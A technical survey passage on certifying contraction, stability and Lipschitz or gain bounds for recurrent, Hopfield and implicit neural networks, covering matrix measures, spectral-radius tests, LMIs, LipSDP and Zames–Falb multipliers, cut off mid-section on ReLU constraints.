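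The diagonal entries keep their signs in the first two formulas because $1 + h a_{ii}$ is positive for small $h$. A neuron that inhibits itself therefore lowers the measure, although it raises the norm. *Matrix Measure Flows* (Kozachkov and Slotine, 2022) bounds the measure below by the largest real part of the eigenvalues and above by the norm. The lower bound usually establishes only local stability in a nonlinear network, while the norm gives global results but is often too strict.

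### Why a negative measure proves contraction

Let two runs of $\dot x = f(x, u)$ receive the same input, and let $\Delta x$ be their gap. Then $\frac{d}{dt}\Delta x = J\,\Delta x$, where $J$ is the average of the Jacobian of $f$ along the line between the two states. Suppose the Jacobian has measure at most $-c$ at every state and input. The measure is a convex function, so averaging cannot raise it above $-c$, and $\mu(J) \le -c$ as well. Over a short time $h$,

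$$\|\Delta x(t+h)\| \le \|I + hJ\|\,\|\Delta x(t)\| + o(h).$$

Subtract $\|\Delta x(t)\|$, divide by $h$ and let $h$ go to zero. The norm of the gap then changes at a rate of at most $-c\,\|\Delta x\|$, and so

$$\|\Delta x(t)\| \le e^{-ct}\,\|\Delta x(0)\|.$$

The same $c$ has to work at every state. Sontag's system $\dot x = -\arctan x$ fails this requirement because the derivative of its right-hand side, although negative everywhere, approaches zero far from the origin.

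ReLU has no derivative at zero, but Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021) prove in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* that, to establish contraction, it is enough to bound the Jacobian's matrix measure wherever the Jacobian exists.

### The worst case over slopes

Davydov and colleagues allow each neuron its own leak rate, collected in a diagonal matrix $L$. The firing-rate network is then $\dot x = -Lx + \sigma(Wx + Bu)$, with Jacobian $-L + DW$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. If the slopes lie in $[d_1, d_2]$, there are $2^n$ corners to check in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, two are enough:

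$$\max_D \mu_\infty(-L + DW) = \max\{\mu_\infty(-L + d_1 W),\ \mu_\infty(-L + d_2 W)\}.$$

Row $i$ of $DW$ contains only the slope of neuron $i$. The sum for that row is a convex function of this slope, so its maximum is at $d_1$ or $d_2$, regardless of the other neurons' slopes. With unit leak rates and slopes in $[0,1]$, the network contracts at rate $\min\{1, 1 - \mu_\infty(W)\}$ if $\mu_\infty(W) < 1$.

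In a Hopfield network the slopes multiply the columns of $W$ instead, so the same argument works with the ℓ1 norm. Swapping the two norms still gives a closed-form condition, but a stricter one. For slopes in $[0,1]$, a negative self-weight then counts as zero, because the worst case removes a neuron's self-inhibition while leaving its inputs from other neurons at full strength.

### The Metzler test and the best weights

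The result depends on the weights $\eta$, and for slopes in $[0,1]$ the best choice has a closed form. Let $\lceil W \rceil$ be the matrix obtained from $W$ by keeping the diagonal and replacing every other entry with its absolute value. This matrix is Metzler, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are non-negative, so its eigenvalue with the largest real part is a real number $\lambda$. The infimum of $\mu_\infty(W)$ over all choices of weights is $\lambda$, and the same holds for $\mu_1(W)$. With unit leak rates, the test for contraction is therefore $\lambda < 1$.

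Consider

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} -1.5 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \lceil W \rceil = \begin{bmatrix} -1.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With equal weights, the two rows give −0.5 and 1, so the test fails. But $\lceil W \rceil$ has the eigenvalue 0.5 with eigenvector $(1, 2)$. With this vector as $\eta$, the rows give $-1.5 + 2 = 0.5$ and $0 + 1/2 = 0.5$, so the continuous-time network contracts with rate 0.5. A positive eigenvector like this, called a Perron eigenvector, gives every row the same value, and any other weights would raise at least one of these values. The weights come from the right eigenvector for the firing-rate network and from the left eigenvector for the Hopfield network.

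For other slope intervals or unequal leak rates, one looks for the smallest $b$ for which some positive vector $\eta$ satisfies

$$\lceil -L + d_1 W \rceil\,\eta \le b\,\eta \quad \text{and} \quad \lceil -L + d_2 W \rceil\,\eta \le b\,\eta.$$

For a fixed $b$ these inequalities are linear in $\eta$, so each step of a bisection over $b$ is a linear program.

Davydov and colleagues show that if $\lambda$ is negative, the network contracts even for non-decreasing activations whose slopes have no upper limit, such as the square of ReLU. Their method is less complete for general Lur'e systems, where one matrix entry can mix the slopes of several neurons. Finding the worst case for given weights then requires a mixed-integer program, and they leave the choice of the best weights as an open problem.

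### Discrete time: the spectral radius of |W|

For the plain recurrent network with slopes in $[-1,1]$, no activation enlarges a difference. Writing $|W|$ for the matrix of absolute values, we have, neuron by neuron,

$$|\Delta x_{t+1}| \le |W|\,|\Delta x_t|.$$

Suppose a positive vector $\eta$ satisfies $|W|\eta \le \alpha\eta$. If every gap $|\Delta x_i|$ is at most $m\eta_i$ now, it is at most $\alpha m\eta_i$ one step later, so the weighted maximum norm shrinks by the factor $\alpha$. Such an $\eta$ exists for some $\alpha < 1$ exactly when the spectral radius of $|W|$, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For any $\alpha$ between the spectral radius and 1, $\eta = (I - |W|/\alpha)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ works, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones.

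The weighted ℓ1 norm gives the same condition, since $|W|$ and its transpose have the same eigenvalues. Restricting the slopes to $[0,1]$ doesn't relax the condition, because the worst case is the identity function, which has slope 1.

El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, applied this spectral-radius condition to implicit networks, which compute their hidden features by solving $x = \sigma(Wx + Uu + b)$. They also point out that the neurons of any ReLU network satisfying the condition can be rescaled so that every row of $|W|$ sums to less than 1, without changing the network's predictions. ReLU networks trained under this row-sum constraint can therefore still represent every input-output map that the spectral-radius condition allows.

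The absolute values are essential. Users of echo state networks, which train only the output weights, often relied on the spectral radius of $W$ itself. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* gives analytical examples in which this number is below 1 and the network still doesn't forget its initial state. A two-neuron ReLU network illustrates the problem:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1.2 & -1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

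The eigenvalues of $W$ have magnitude 0.63. But a large negative bias on the second neuron keeps it at zero until the first neuron's state exceeds the size of the bias. Until then, small differences in the first neuron's state grow by 20 per cent per step. The spectral radius of $|W|$ is 1.91, so the network fails the correct test.

### Comparison with the Euclidean tests

Every network that passes the $|W|$ test also passes the diagonal Euclidean test, with the same factor $\alpha$. To prove this, take positive vectors $r$ and $s$ with $|W| r \le \alpha r$ and $|W|^\top s \le \alpha s$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

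$$(Wx)_i^2 \le \Big(\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j\Big)\Big(\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, \frac{x_j^2}{r_j}\Big) \le \alpha\, r_i \sum_j |W_{ij}|\, \frac{x_j^2}{r_j}.$$

Multiply by $q_i = s_i/r_i$ and sum over $i$:

$$\sum_i q_i (Wx)_i^2 \le \alpha \sum_j \frac{x_j^2}{r_j} \sum_i s_i |W_{ij}| \le \alpha^2 \sum_j q_j x_j^2.$$

This is $W^\top Q W \preceq \alpha^2 Q$ with $Q = \mathrm{diag}(q)$, the condition for Schur diagonal stability.

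The converse is false. Let $W$ be 0.9 times a rotation by 45 degrees. Since $W^\top W = 0.81\,I$, the Euclidean test succeeds with $Q = I$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. But every entry of $|W|$ is about 0.64, so its spectral radius is about 1.27, which is above 1, and the tests in the sum and maximum norms fail.

The difference is much bigger for large, dense matrices with mixed signs. A 64-neuron network can have weights of $\pm 0.1125$ with the signs arranged so that $W^\top W = 0.81\,I$ again, and then $|W|$ has spectral radius 7.2. If no weight is negative, $|W| = W$, and requiring the spectral radius of $|W|$ to be below 1 is no stricter than necessary, because the identity activation already requires this of $W$.

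In continuous time, neither kind of test contains the other. The network with weights $k$ and $-k$ off the diagonal, which has a Euclidean certificate for $k < 2$, passes the Metzler test only for $k < 1$. However, strong self-inhibition can reverse the order. Take

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} -4.5 & 5 \\ -5 & -4.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

with unit leak rates and slopes in $[0,1]$. Each row gives $-4.5 + 5 = 0.5$, so the network contracts in the ordinary maximum norm with rate 0.5. No Euclidean distance with a constant $P$ can show this. Turning the plane by 90 degrees exchanges the case where only the first neuron is active with the case where only the second is. If some $P$ worked for both cases, the average of $P$ and its turned copy would work too, and this average is a multiple of the identity. But with $P = I$ and only the first neuron active, the matrix that should be negative definite is

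$$\begin{bmatrix} -11 & 5 \\ 5 & -2 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose determinant is −3.

### Size, single neurons and deleted connections

The $|W|$ test remains practical for networks that are too large for a semidefinite program. With 10,000 neurons, a full matrix $P$ has about 50 million unknown entries, while the certificate in the maximum norm is a vector $\eta$ of 10,000 numbers. Repeated multiplication by $|W|$ usually finds such a vector, and one more multiplication checks that $|W|\eta \le \alpha\eta$. With a similar vector for the transpose, the proof above gives a Euclidean certificate without a solver.

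The test also bounds each neuron separately. If the input changes by at most $\delta$ in each channel, where $\delta$ is a vector, repeated use of the one-step inequality gives

$$|\Delta x_t| \le |W|^t\,|\Delta x_0| + (I - |W|)^{-1}\,|U|\,\delta.$$

For the two-neuron network with rows $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, the inverse has rows $(2, 8)$ and $(0, 2)$. With $U = I$, an input change of 0.1 to the second neuron can shift the first by up to 0.8 in the long run, but the same change to the first neuron does not affect the second. El Ghaoui and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for implicit networks and extended it to a matrix bounding the effect of each input on each output. For a classifier with ten classes, this matrix had clearly larger entries for some classes than for others. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) applies the same bound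 to controllers that solve an implicit equation at every time step.

Setting a weight to zero never raises the spectral radius of $|W|$, so deleting a connection cannot invalidate a certificate based on it. Davydov and colleagues prove the continuous-time version for deleting connections between different neurons and for removing whole neurons. Their result excludes deleting self-connections, because a negative self-weight may be stabilising the network.

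A Euclidean certificate can fail when connections are deleted. The 64-neuron network above has such a certificate with $\alpha = 0.9$. If its signs follow the standard Hadamard pattern, the first row is all positive and every other row has 32 positive weights, so deleting the negative weights leaves a matrix with spectral radius at least 3.6. With ReLU and positive starting states, the hidden state then grows without bound. Davydov and colleagues give a three-neuron example for Lyapunov diagonal stability, in which deleting one connection from a stable network produces a mode that grows like $e^{1.2t}$.

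### Implicit networks

The solution of an implicit network's equation is the resting state of a recurrent network under constant input, so passing a contraction test guarantees that the solution exists and is unique. If the $|W|$ test succeeds, one can find the solution by running the discrete-time network. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues replaced this test with the weaker requirement $\mu_\infty(W) < 1$ in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021), and *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same requirement.

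Under the weaker requirement the plain iteration may diverge, so Jafarpour and colleagues move only part of the way at each step:

$$x \leftarrow (1-a)\,x + a\,\sigma(Wx + Uu + b).$$

In the example where $W$ has rows $(-1.5, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the spectral radius of $|W|$ is 2, but the iteration with $a = 0.4$ contracts by a factor of 0.8 per step.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, with 100 hidden features and five training runs per model, their networks reached an average best accuracy of 97.72 per cent. Networks restricted by the row sums of $|W|$ reached 97.21 per cent, and monotone operator networks, which use a Euclidean condition, reached 97.62 per cent. The weaker requirement raised accuracy by about half a percentage point over the row-sum condition but increased training time from 5.8 to 9.8 seconds per epoch.

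The effect on robustness was larger. A penalty on the certified input-output bound reduced it by two orders of magnitude, and the networks were more robust than both alternatives to an attack that partly inverts the pixels. On the CIFAR-10 image set, they also had better certified robustness to small changes in every pixel than the monotone operator network. That comparison is uneven because the monotone operator network's bound was Euclidean, and converting it to the maximum norm multiplied it by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. But the new networks also did better under a direct gradient-based attack, which involves no such conversion.

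Gokhale and colleagues have since reported accuracies of 99.33 per cent on MNIST and, with augmented training data, 82.30 per cent on CIFAR-10 for networks that satisfy their Euclidean condition. The weights of these networks also depend on the input, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the norm.

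## Bounding how much a trained network amplifies input changes

A contraction certificate proves that the effect of a network's starting state fades, but it only loosely bounds how far an input change can move the output. One example is the two-neuron network with weight rows $(0.5,\,2)$ and $(0,\,0.5)$, where each neuron has its own input and the output is the state. The earlier certificate had $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.61$, so summing the geometric series gives a gain of at most $10/(1 - 0.61)$, or about 26. With ReLU activations the true gain is about 8.5, which a semidefinite program finds by minimising the gain bound directly.

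### One inequality for every length

Let two runs of a trained network receive different inputs. As before, $\Delta x$ is the gap between their states and $\Delta w$ the gap one step later. Let $\Delta u$ be the difference between their inputs, and let the output be $y_t = G h_t$ plus a constant. The activations now receive the difference $W\Delta x + U\Delta u$. We look for $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$ such that all vectors $\Delta x$, $\Delta u$ and $\Delta w$ satisfy

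$$\Delta w^\top P \Delta w - \Delta x^\top P \Delta x + |\Delta y|^2 - \gamma^2 |\Delta u|^2 + 2\,\Delta w^\top Q\,(W\Delta x + U\Delta u - \Delta w) \le 0.$$

Control theorists call this an incremental dissipation inequality, because they think of $V = \Delta x^\top P \Delta x$ as stored energy. In real runs the term with $Q$ is never negative, so we can drop it:

$$|\Delta y_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 |\Delta u_t|^2 + V_t - V_{t+1}.$$

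Summing from step 0 to step $T$, as for a Lyapunov function, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} |\Delta y_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} |\Delta u_t|^2 + V_0.$$

If both runs start from the same state, then $V_0 = 0$ and $\gamma$ bounds the incremental gain for every $T$. Otherwise, $V_0$ bounds the extra output change that the difference between the initial states can cause.

The inequality holds for all vectors exactly when

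$$\begin{bmatrix} G^\top G - P & 0 & W^\top Q \\ 0 & -\gamma^2 I & U^\top Q \\ QW & QU & P - 2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

For a trained network the weights are constants, so this is an LMI in $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma^2$. A solver can minimise $\gamma^2$ in one run, without the bisection used to find the contraction factor. Manchester and colleagues add the same gain terms to their training condition.

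For the neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.8\,h_t + u_t)$, the choice $P = Q = 5$ and $\gamma = 5$ turns the left-hand side of the dissipation inequality into

$$-4(\Delta x - \Delta w)^2 - (\Delta w - 5\Delta u)^2,$$

which is never positive. This reproduces the gain of 5 from the geometric series.

In the two-neuron example, $P = Q = \mathrm{diag}(2,\,35.9)$ proves that the gain is at most 8.5. This bound is almost tight for ReLU. Large positive inputs keep both neurons active, so the network is linear, and a constant input change in the worst direction then produces a gain approaching 8.47.

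### What "infeasible" means

If a solver correctly reports that the program is infeasible, no $P$ and $Q$ of this form exist for any $\gamma$. The network may still be stable and have a small gain. Consider

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 3 & -3 \end{bmatrix}$$

with the same input and bias for both neurons. Both compute the same number, so their states are equal after the first step, the difference $h_1 - h_2$ vanishes, and every later state depends only on the latest input. The gain from input to state is $\sqrt2$.

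Yet the program is infeasible. The slope inequalities also allow a network whose first activation is the identity and whose second is constant, and in that network a gap in $h_1$ triples at every step. A certificate would have to cover this network as well as the original, so none exists. Inequalities that link neurons can use the fact that the two neurons share an activation.

Some methods search only part of the feasible set, so a failure doesn't even show that the LMI has no solution. The search in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* alternates between groups of unknowns and returns "UNKNOWN" if it finds no certificate within a set number of rounds. A solver can also run out of memory or stop because of rounding errors.

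### Unrolling to a chosen length

The program above descends from one for feedforward networks, LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. For one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_1\sigma(W_0 x + b_0) + b_1$, it minimises $L^2$ subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix} -L^2 I & W_0^\top Q \\ QW_0 & W_1^\top W_1 - 2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

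and then $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L|x - x'|$ for all inputs. There is no $P$ because no state passes to a next step. Deeper networks lead to a larger matrix with one diagonal block of multipliers per layer. A faster and looser variant uses a single multiplier for each layer. The variant that couples every pair of neurons relies on the invalid multipliers described earlier.

For a classifier, such a bound $L$ guarantees that if the winning score for an input leads by $m$, no change to that input smaller than $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can alter the class.

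Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, apply LipSDP to a recurrent network unrolled over $N$ steps and call the method RNN-SDP. It bounds the change in the last output by

$$|\Delta y_N|^2 \le L_N^2\Big(|\Delta h_0|^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{N} |\Delta u_t|^2\Big).$$

The starting state also counts as an input. This is useful in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly restarts the model from an estimated state to plan a few steps ahead, so errors in that estimate never have time to fade.

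Each length needs its own program, so covering every length up to 100 means solving 100 programs and taking the largest result. With 64 neurons and 3 inputs, the matrix for 100 steps has 6,764 rows, while the LMI that covers all lengths has 131.

Unrolling can give a tighter bound for the chosen length because each time step has its own multipliers. For runs that start from the same state, the unrolled bound is never looser than the bound for all lengths, since copying the same $Q$ to every step gives a valid certificate.

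### How loose the bounds are

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024, *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*). Researchers therefore bound it from both sides. The certificate gives an upper bound, and the ratio of output change to input change between any two runs gives a lower bound. The certificate overestimates the constant by at most the gap between the two bounds. Part of that gap may exist because the search missed the inputs that produce the largest ratio.

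Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP this way on a simulated system of three tanks in a row. The inputs are the inflows and the outputs are the water levels. Each tank drains into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 one-second steps from this model and used 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for validation.

The experiment used 100 trained tanh networks. The training loss was the mean squared error after the first 25 steps plus a penalty that rose steeply once the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix exceeded 1. Training stopped only when this norm was below 1 and the validation loss had not improved for ten epochs. Every network therefore already passed the simplest contraction test, so the results do not show how well the method works on networks that are harder to certify.

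Two searches produced the lower bounds. The first drew ten million random input sequences and added small Gaussian perturbations. The second used gradient ascent to choose both the input and its perturbation, and kept the best of five random starts.

At length 1, the certified bound was less than 1 per cent above the gradient search's result, averaged over the 100 networks. The gap widened with length and levelled off at about 30 per cent. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute this to approximation errors that accumulate over the steps. A more specific cause may be that the certificate assumes every neuron is at the steepest point of its tanh. A suitable starting state can put them all there at length 1, but three inflows generally cannot hold them there over several steps.

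Sensitivity was highest for short sequences, where the starting state still matters, and levelled off after about ten steps. The largest bound over all lengths therefore comes from short sequences, where the method is nearly exact. Random sampling found much lower sensitivity than gradient search, and the gap widened as the sequences grew longer, so relying on sampling alone would have made the networks seem safer than they were.

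The experiment also tested whether known input limits lower the bounds. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, had developed the idea for feedforward networks. Their method bounds the input to each neuron and narrows the neuron's slope interval to match. For example, a tanh neuron that only receives values between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42. In the tank networks, limiting the inputs to $[-1,1]$ lowered the bounds by only 1.1 per cent on average. Tanh is steepest at zero, so the maximum slope falls only for neurons whose input range excludes zero.

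Hamelbeck and Schiffer do not report the number of hidden neurons or the running times, so their results do not show how far the method scales.

The choice of lower bound matters too. Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and concluded from the small gap that their bounds nearly matched the true constants of MNIST classifiers. However, this product is not always a lower bound for a ReLU network. The function

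$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its weights is 2. LipSDP also gives 2, so the comparison would suggest a perfect result where the bound is twice the truth. The product measures what the network would do with identity activations, which any bound for the whole class has to cover. Lower bounds from actual pairs of inputs avoid this problem.

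### Total change and change at each step

An incremental gain compares sums of squares over time. This suits a disturbance that is brief or fades, such as a single faulty sensor reading. For noise that never stops, it can permit a very large output change. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ for $T$ steps, the total input change is $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$, and a gain of $\gamma$ allows a single output to change by

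$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{T}.$$

For the tanh neuron, the gain bound of 5 allows the output to change by 5 when the input is off by 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps, although two tanh states cannot differ by more than 2. The neuron's δISS bound limits the change to 0.05 at every step.

RNN-SDP bounds only the last output, but it has the same weakness because it also adds up the input changes over all steps. At length 100, if every input has a constant error of $\epsilon$, the bound allows the last output to change by up to $10\,L_{100}\,\epsilon$. In the tank experiment, the worst inputs found by gradient search were identical until shortly before the end. Earlier changes had little effect on the last output, but they still increase the bound.

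A bound for each step needs δISS or a peak-to-peak gain, which compares the largest output change at any step with the largest input change at any step. A small change to the LMI provides one. We require $G^\top G \preceq P$, so that $|\Delta y|^2 \le V$, and ask for

$$V_{t+1} \le \alpha^2 V_t + \mu\,|\Delta u_t|^2.$$

For a fixed $\alpha < 1$, this leads to an LMI in $P$, $Q$ and $\mu$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 P & 0 & W^\top Q \\ 0 & -\mu I & U^\top Q \\ QW & QU & P - 2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

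Two runs from the same starting state then satisfy

$$\max_t |\Delta y_t| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{1-\alpha^2}}\;\max_t |\Delta u_t|.$$

For the tanh neuron, $P = Q = 1$, $\alpha^2 = 0.8$ and $\mu = 5$ give $\sqrt{5/0.2} = 5$, the same constant as the δISS bound.

The worst-case gain over a whole sequence is never smaller than the worst-case constant for a single output. Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound the last output because they were concerned that a ratio over the whole sequence could hide the sensitivity of a single step. In their example, the inputs change by 4 and then 3, and the outputs by 5 and then 0, so the ratio is $5/5 = 1$ for the whole sequence but $5/4 = 1.25$ for the first step alone. The whole-sequence ratio hides the first step's sensitivity for that pair of runs, but the worst-case gain does not, because an attacker who leaves the second input unchanged achieves at least 1.25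 over the whole sequence as well.

### Bounds from interval arithmetic

One can also bound the network's Jacobian directly over a limited region of inputs. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so Clarke's generalised gradient replaces the derivative and, at zero, contains every slope from 0 to 1. *Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Guo, Li and Farjudian, 2023) encloses this gradient with interval arithmetic and repeatedly bisects the input region. This gives a certified estimate of the Lipschitz constant and identifies the part of the region where the network is most sensitive. The method extends work on feedforward networks in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022).

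The intervals are computed from the network's actual activation function, so they avoid the looseness that comes from allowing every activation any slope in $[0,1]$. But the guarantee holds only for a fixed sequence length, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer note that it also assumes a fixed starting state. The computation needed for bisection grows quickly. For example, 3 inputs over 10 steps give 30 input dimensions, and halving each of them once produces about a billion boxes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) use linear bounds to limit the Jacobian's size in the maximum norm, which gives tighter results without relying on bisection alone.

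### How cost grows with size

For a network with one hidden layer, the per-neuron version of LipSDP took about 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds, about 140 times as long, with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting a 500-layer network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which loosens the overall bound. Pauli and colleagues treat layers as time steps and replace the large semidefinite program with a recursion over the layers.

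A feedforward network in a loop with a linear system raises the same problem. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* compares three ways to bound the gain of this loop. The full program includes every neuron. The small-gain test replaces the network with its Lipschitz constant, which discards all information about how the network interacts with the rest of the loop. The reduced method first computes a certificate for the network's earlier layers, then solves LMIs whose size depends on the linear system and the last two layers, not the network's depth.

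The table shows the lowest gain bound achieved with each approach. The first four rows are for networks with 50 neurons per layer. The last row is for a simulated spacecraft docking manoeuvre with a tanh network and uncertain thrusters.

| Loop | Full program | Reduced method | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state system, 60 layers | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| Five-state system, 60 layers | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
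| One-state system, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state system, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the full program worked for 60 layers, or 3,000 neurons, but failed for 80. These linear systems have at most five states, so $P$ is tiny. In a plain recurrent network, every neuron is a state, so a full $P$ grows with the square of the number of neurons and the program reaches its limit at a much smaller network size. A diagonal $P$ takes less computation, but may raise the bound or leave the program without a solution.

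## Tighter constraints that link neurons and time steps

Diagonal multipliers cannot use the fact that the neurons in a layer usually share one activation. Consider two ReLU neurons with identical weights and no bias,

$$h_{i,t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{i,t} + u_t), \qquad i = 1, 2,$$

which both start at zero, and let the output be $y_t = h_{1,t} - h_{2,t}$. The neurons always agree, so the output is always zero. But the neuron-by-neuron inequalities also allow the first activation to be the identity and the second to be constantly zero. In that network a steady input of 1 drives the output towards 2, so no certificate with diagonal multipliers can prove a gain below 2.

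The slope condition holds for any two inputs to the same function, and these may be the inputs of two different neurons. If $v_i$ is the input to activation $i$ and $w_i$ its output, then

$$(w_1 - w_2)\big[(v_1 - v_2) - (w_1 - w_2)\big] \ge 0.$$

Let $\delta$ be $h_1 - h_2$ now and $\delta'$ the same difference one step later. The inequality becomes $\delta'(0.5\,\delta - \delta') \ge 0$. With $V = \tfrac43\delta^2$ and the multiplier $\tfrac43$, the dissipation inequality has the left-hand side

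$$\tfrac43\delta'^2 - \tfrac43\delta^2 + \delta^2 + \tfrac83\,\delta'(0.5\,\delta - \delta') = -\tfrac13(2\delta' - \delta)^2,$$

which is never positive. The input $u$ does not appear, so this certificate proves a gain of zero.

### Comparing neurons with each other

For a whole layer, one can add up the inequalities for single neurons, with weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and those for pairs, with weights $\gamma_{ij} \ge 0$. If the activation is zero at zero, the result is $w^\top Q\,(v - w) \ge 0$. For two neurons,

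$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} \lambda_1 + \gamma & -\gamma \\ -\gamma & \lambda_2 + \gamma \end{bmatrix}.$$

Such a matrix is doubly hyperdominant, meaning that no off-diagonal entry is positive and no row or column has a negative sum. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction, although its printed definition reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries.

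$Q$ need not be symmetric. Because the slopes lie in $[0,1]$, both $w_i$ and $v_i - w_i$ are nondecreasing in $v_i$, so the two lists have the same order across the neurons. The sum of products of two lists is largest when both have the same order, so shifting one list around a cycle of neurons cannot increase the sum. This rearrangement argument, due to Willems and Brockett, applies to every doubly hyperdominant matrix. No larger class of matrices $Q$ works for all activations with slopes in $[0,1]$ that pass through the origin.

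### Comparing a neuron with its own past

A neuron also uses the same function at every time step, so its present can take the place of one neuron in the comparison and its past the place of another. Zames and Falb developed this idea in the 1960s. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives their result from convexity in continuous time, and the argument carries over to discrete time. Write $z_t = v_t - w_t$. Since $w$ never decreases when $z$ increases, there is a convex function $F$ whose slope at $z$ is $w$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

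$$w_t\,(z_t - z_{t-i}) \ge F(z_t) - F(z_{t-i}).$$

Summed over all time steps, the right-hand side cancels for signals of finite energy. This leaves $\sum_t w_t z_t \ge \sum_t w_t z_{t-i}$ for every shift $i$. Combining different shifts gives

$$\sum_t w_t \sum_{i=-N}^{N} m_i\, z_{t-i} \ge 0 \quad \text{if } m_i \le 0 \text{ for } i \ne 0 \text{ and } \sum_i m_i \ge 0.$$

The weights $m_i$ form a Zames–Falb multiplier with a finite impulse response, because they cover only a limited number of time steps. For odd activations such as tanh, the weights other than $m_0$ may have either sign, as long as their absolute values add up to no more than $m_0$. ReLU is not odd, so it allows only the smaller class of multipliers, in which the signs of these weights are fixed.

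In a layer of several neurons, a matrix $Q_i$ replaces each $m_i$ and links every pair of neurons at that time lag. The entries must be non-positive except on the diagonal of $Q_0$, and each row and column sum, taken over all lags, must be non-negative.

To use this in a certificate, one adds a filter that stores the last $N$ inputs and outputs of the activations. The augmented state $\hat x_t$ contains the network's state and these stored values. Let $r_t$ collect the present and stored values of $v$ and $w$, and let $M$ be the symmetric matrix for which $r_t^\top M r_t$ is the contribution of step $t$ to the inequality. The next augmented state, $r_t$ and the output are all linear in $(\hat x_t, w_t, u_t)$. Calling the three corresponding matrices $F_x$, $R$ and $Y$, the condition for a gain of at most $\gamma$ is

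$$F_x^\top P F_x - \mathrm{diag}(P,\, 0,\, \gamma^2 I) + Y^\top Y + R^\top M R \preceq 0.$$

This is an LMI in $P$, $\gamma^2$ and the weights inside $M$. Its Lyapunov function may depend on past activations as well as the current state.

**Hard IQCs.** An IQC is hard if the sum of $r_t^\top M r_t$ from 0 to $T$ is non-negative for every $T$. The multiplier above gives a hard IQC when the filter starts from zero, because stopping the sum at $T$ only deletes non-positive off-diagonal entries from a large doubly hyperdominant matrix, and the resulting matrix is still doubly hyperdominant. With $P \succeq 0$, the usual summation then gives a bound for each sequence length.

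A soft IQC guarantees only that the infinite sum is non-negative, and only for signals of finite energy. Its partial sums may be negative, so the argument for each finite length no longer works. The frequency-domain theorem of Megretski and Rantzer can still prove input-output stability from a soft IQC, and it does not require $P$ to be positive semidefinite.

Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*, implemented both the hard and soft versions of the search and found almost no difference. On their first benchmark, with odd activations, the largest slope they could certify was 13.5215 with the hard version and 13.5162 with the soft one.

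In the same benchmark, which has one activation in feedback with a linear system, adding memory through a filter raises the largest certified slope from 0.79 to 13.03, or to 13.53 if the activation is odd. A linear activation destabilises the loop at a slope of 36.1. It is not known whether the loop is always stable between these limits, but Carrasco and colleagues conjecture that where no Zames–Falb multiplier exists, some activation in the class destabilises the loop. They also prove that a long enough finite filter can replace any time-invariant Zames–Falb multiplier. In practice, very long filters gave slightly worse results because of rounding errors.

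### Constraints specific to ReLU

Three relations determine the output $w$ of a ReLU from its input $v$:

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w\,(w - v) = 0.$$

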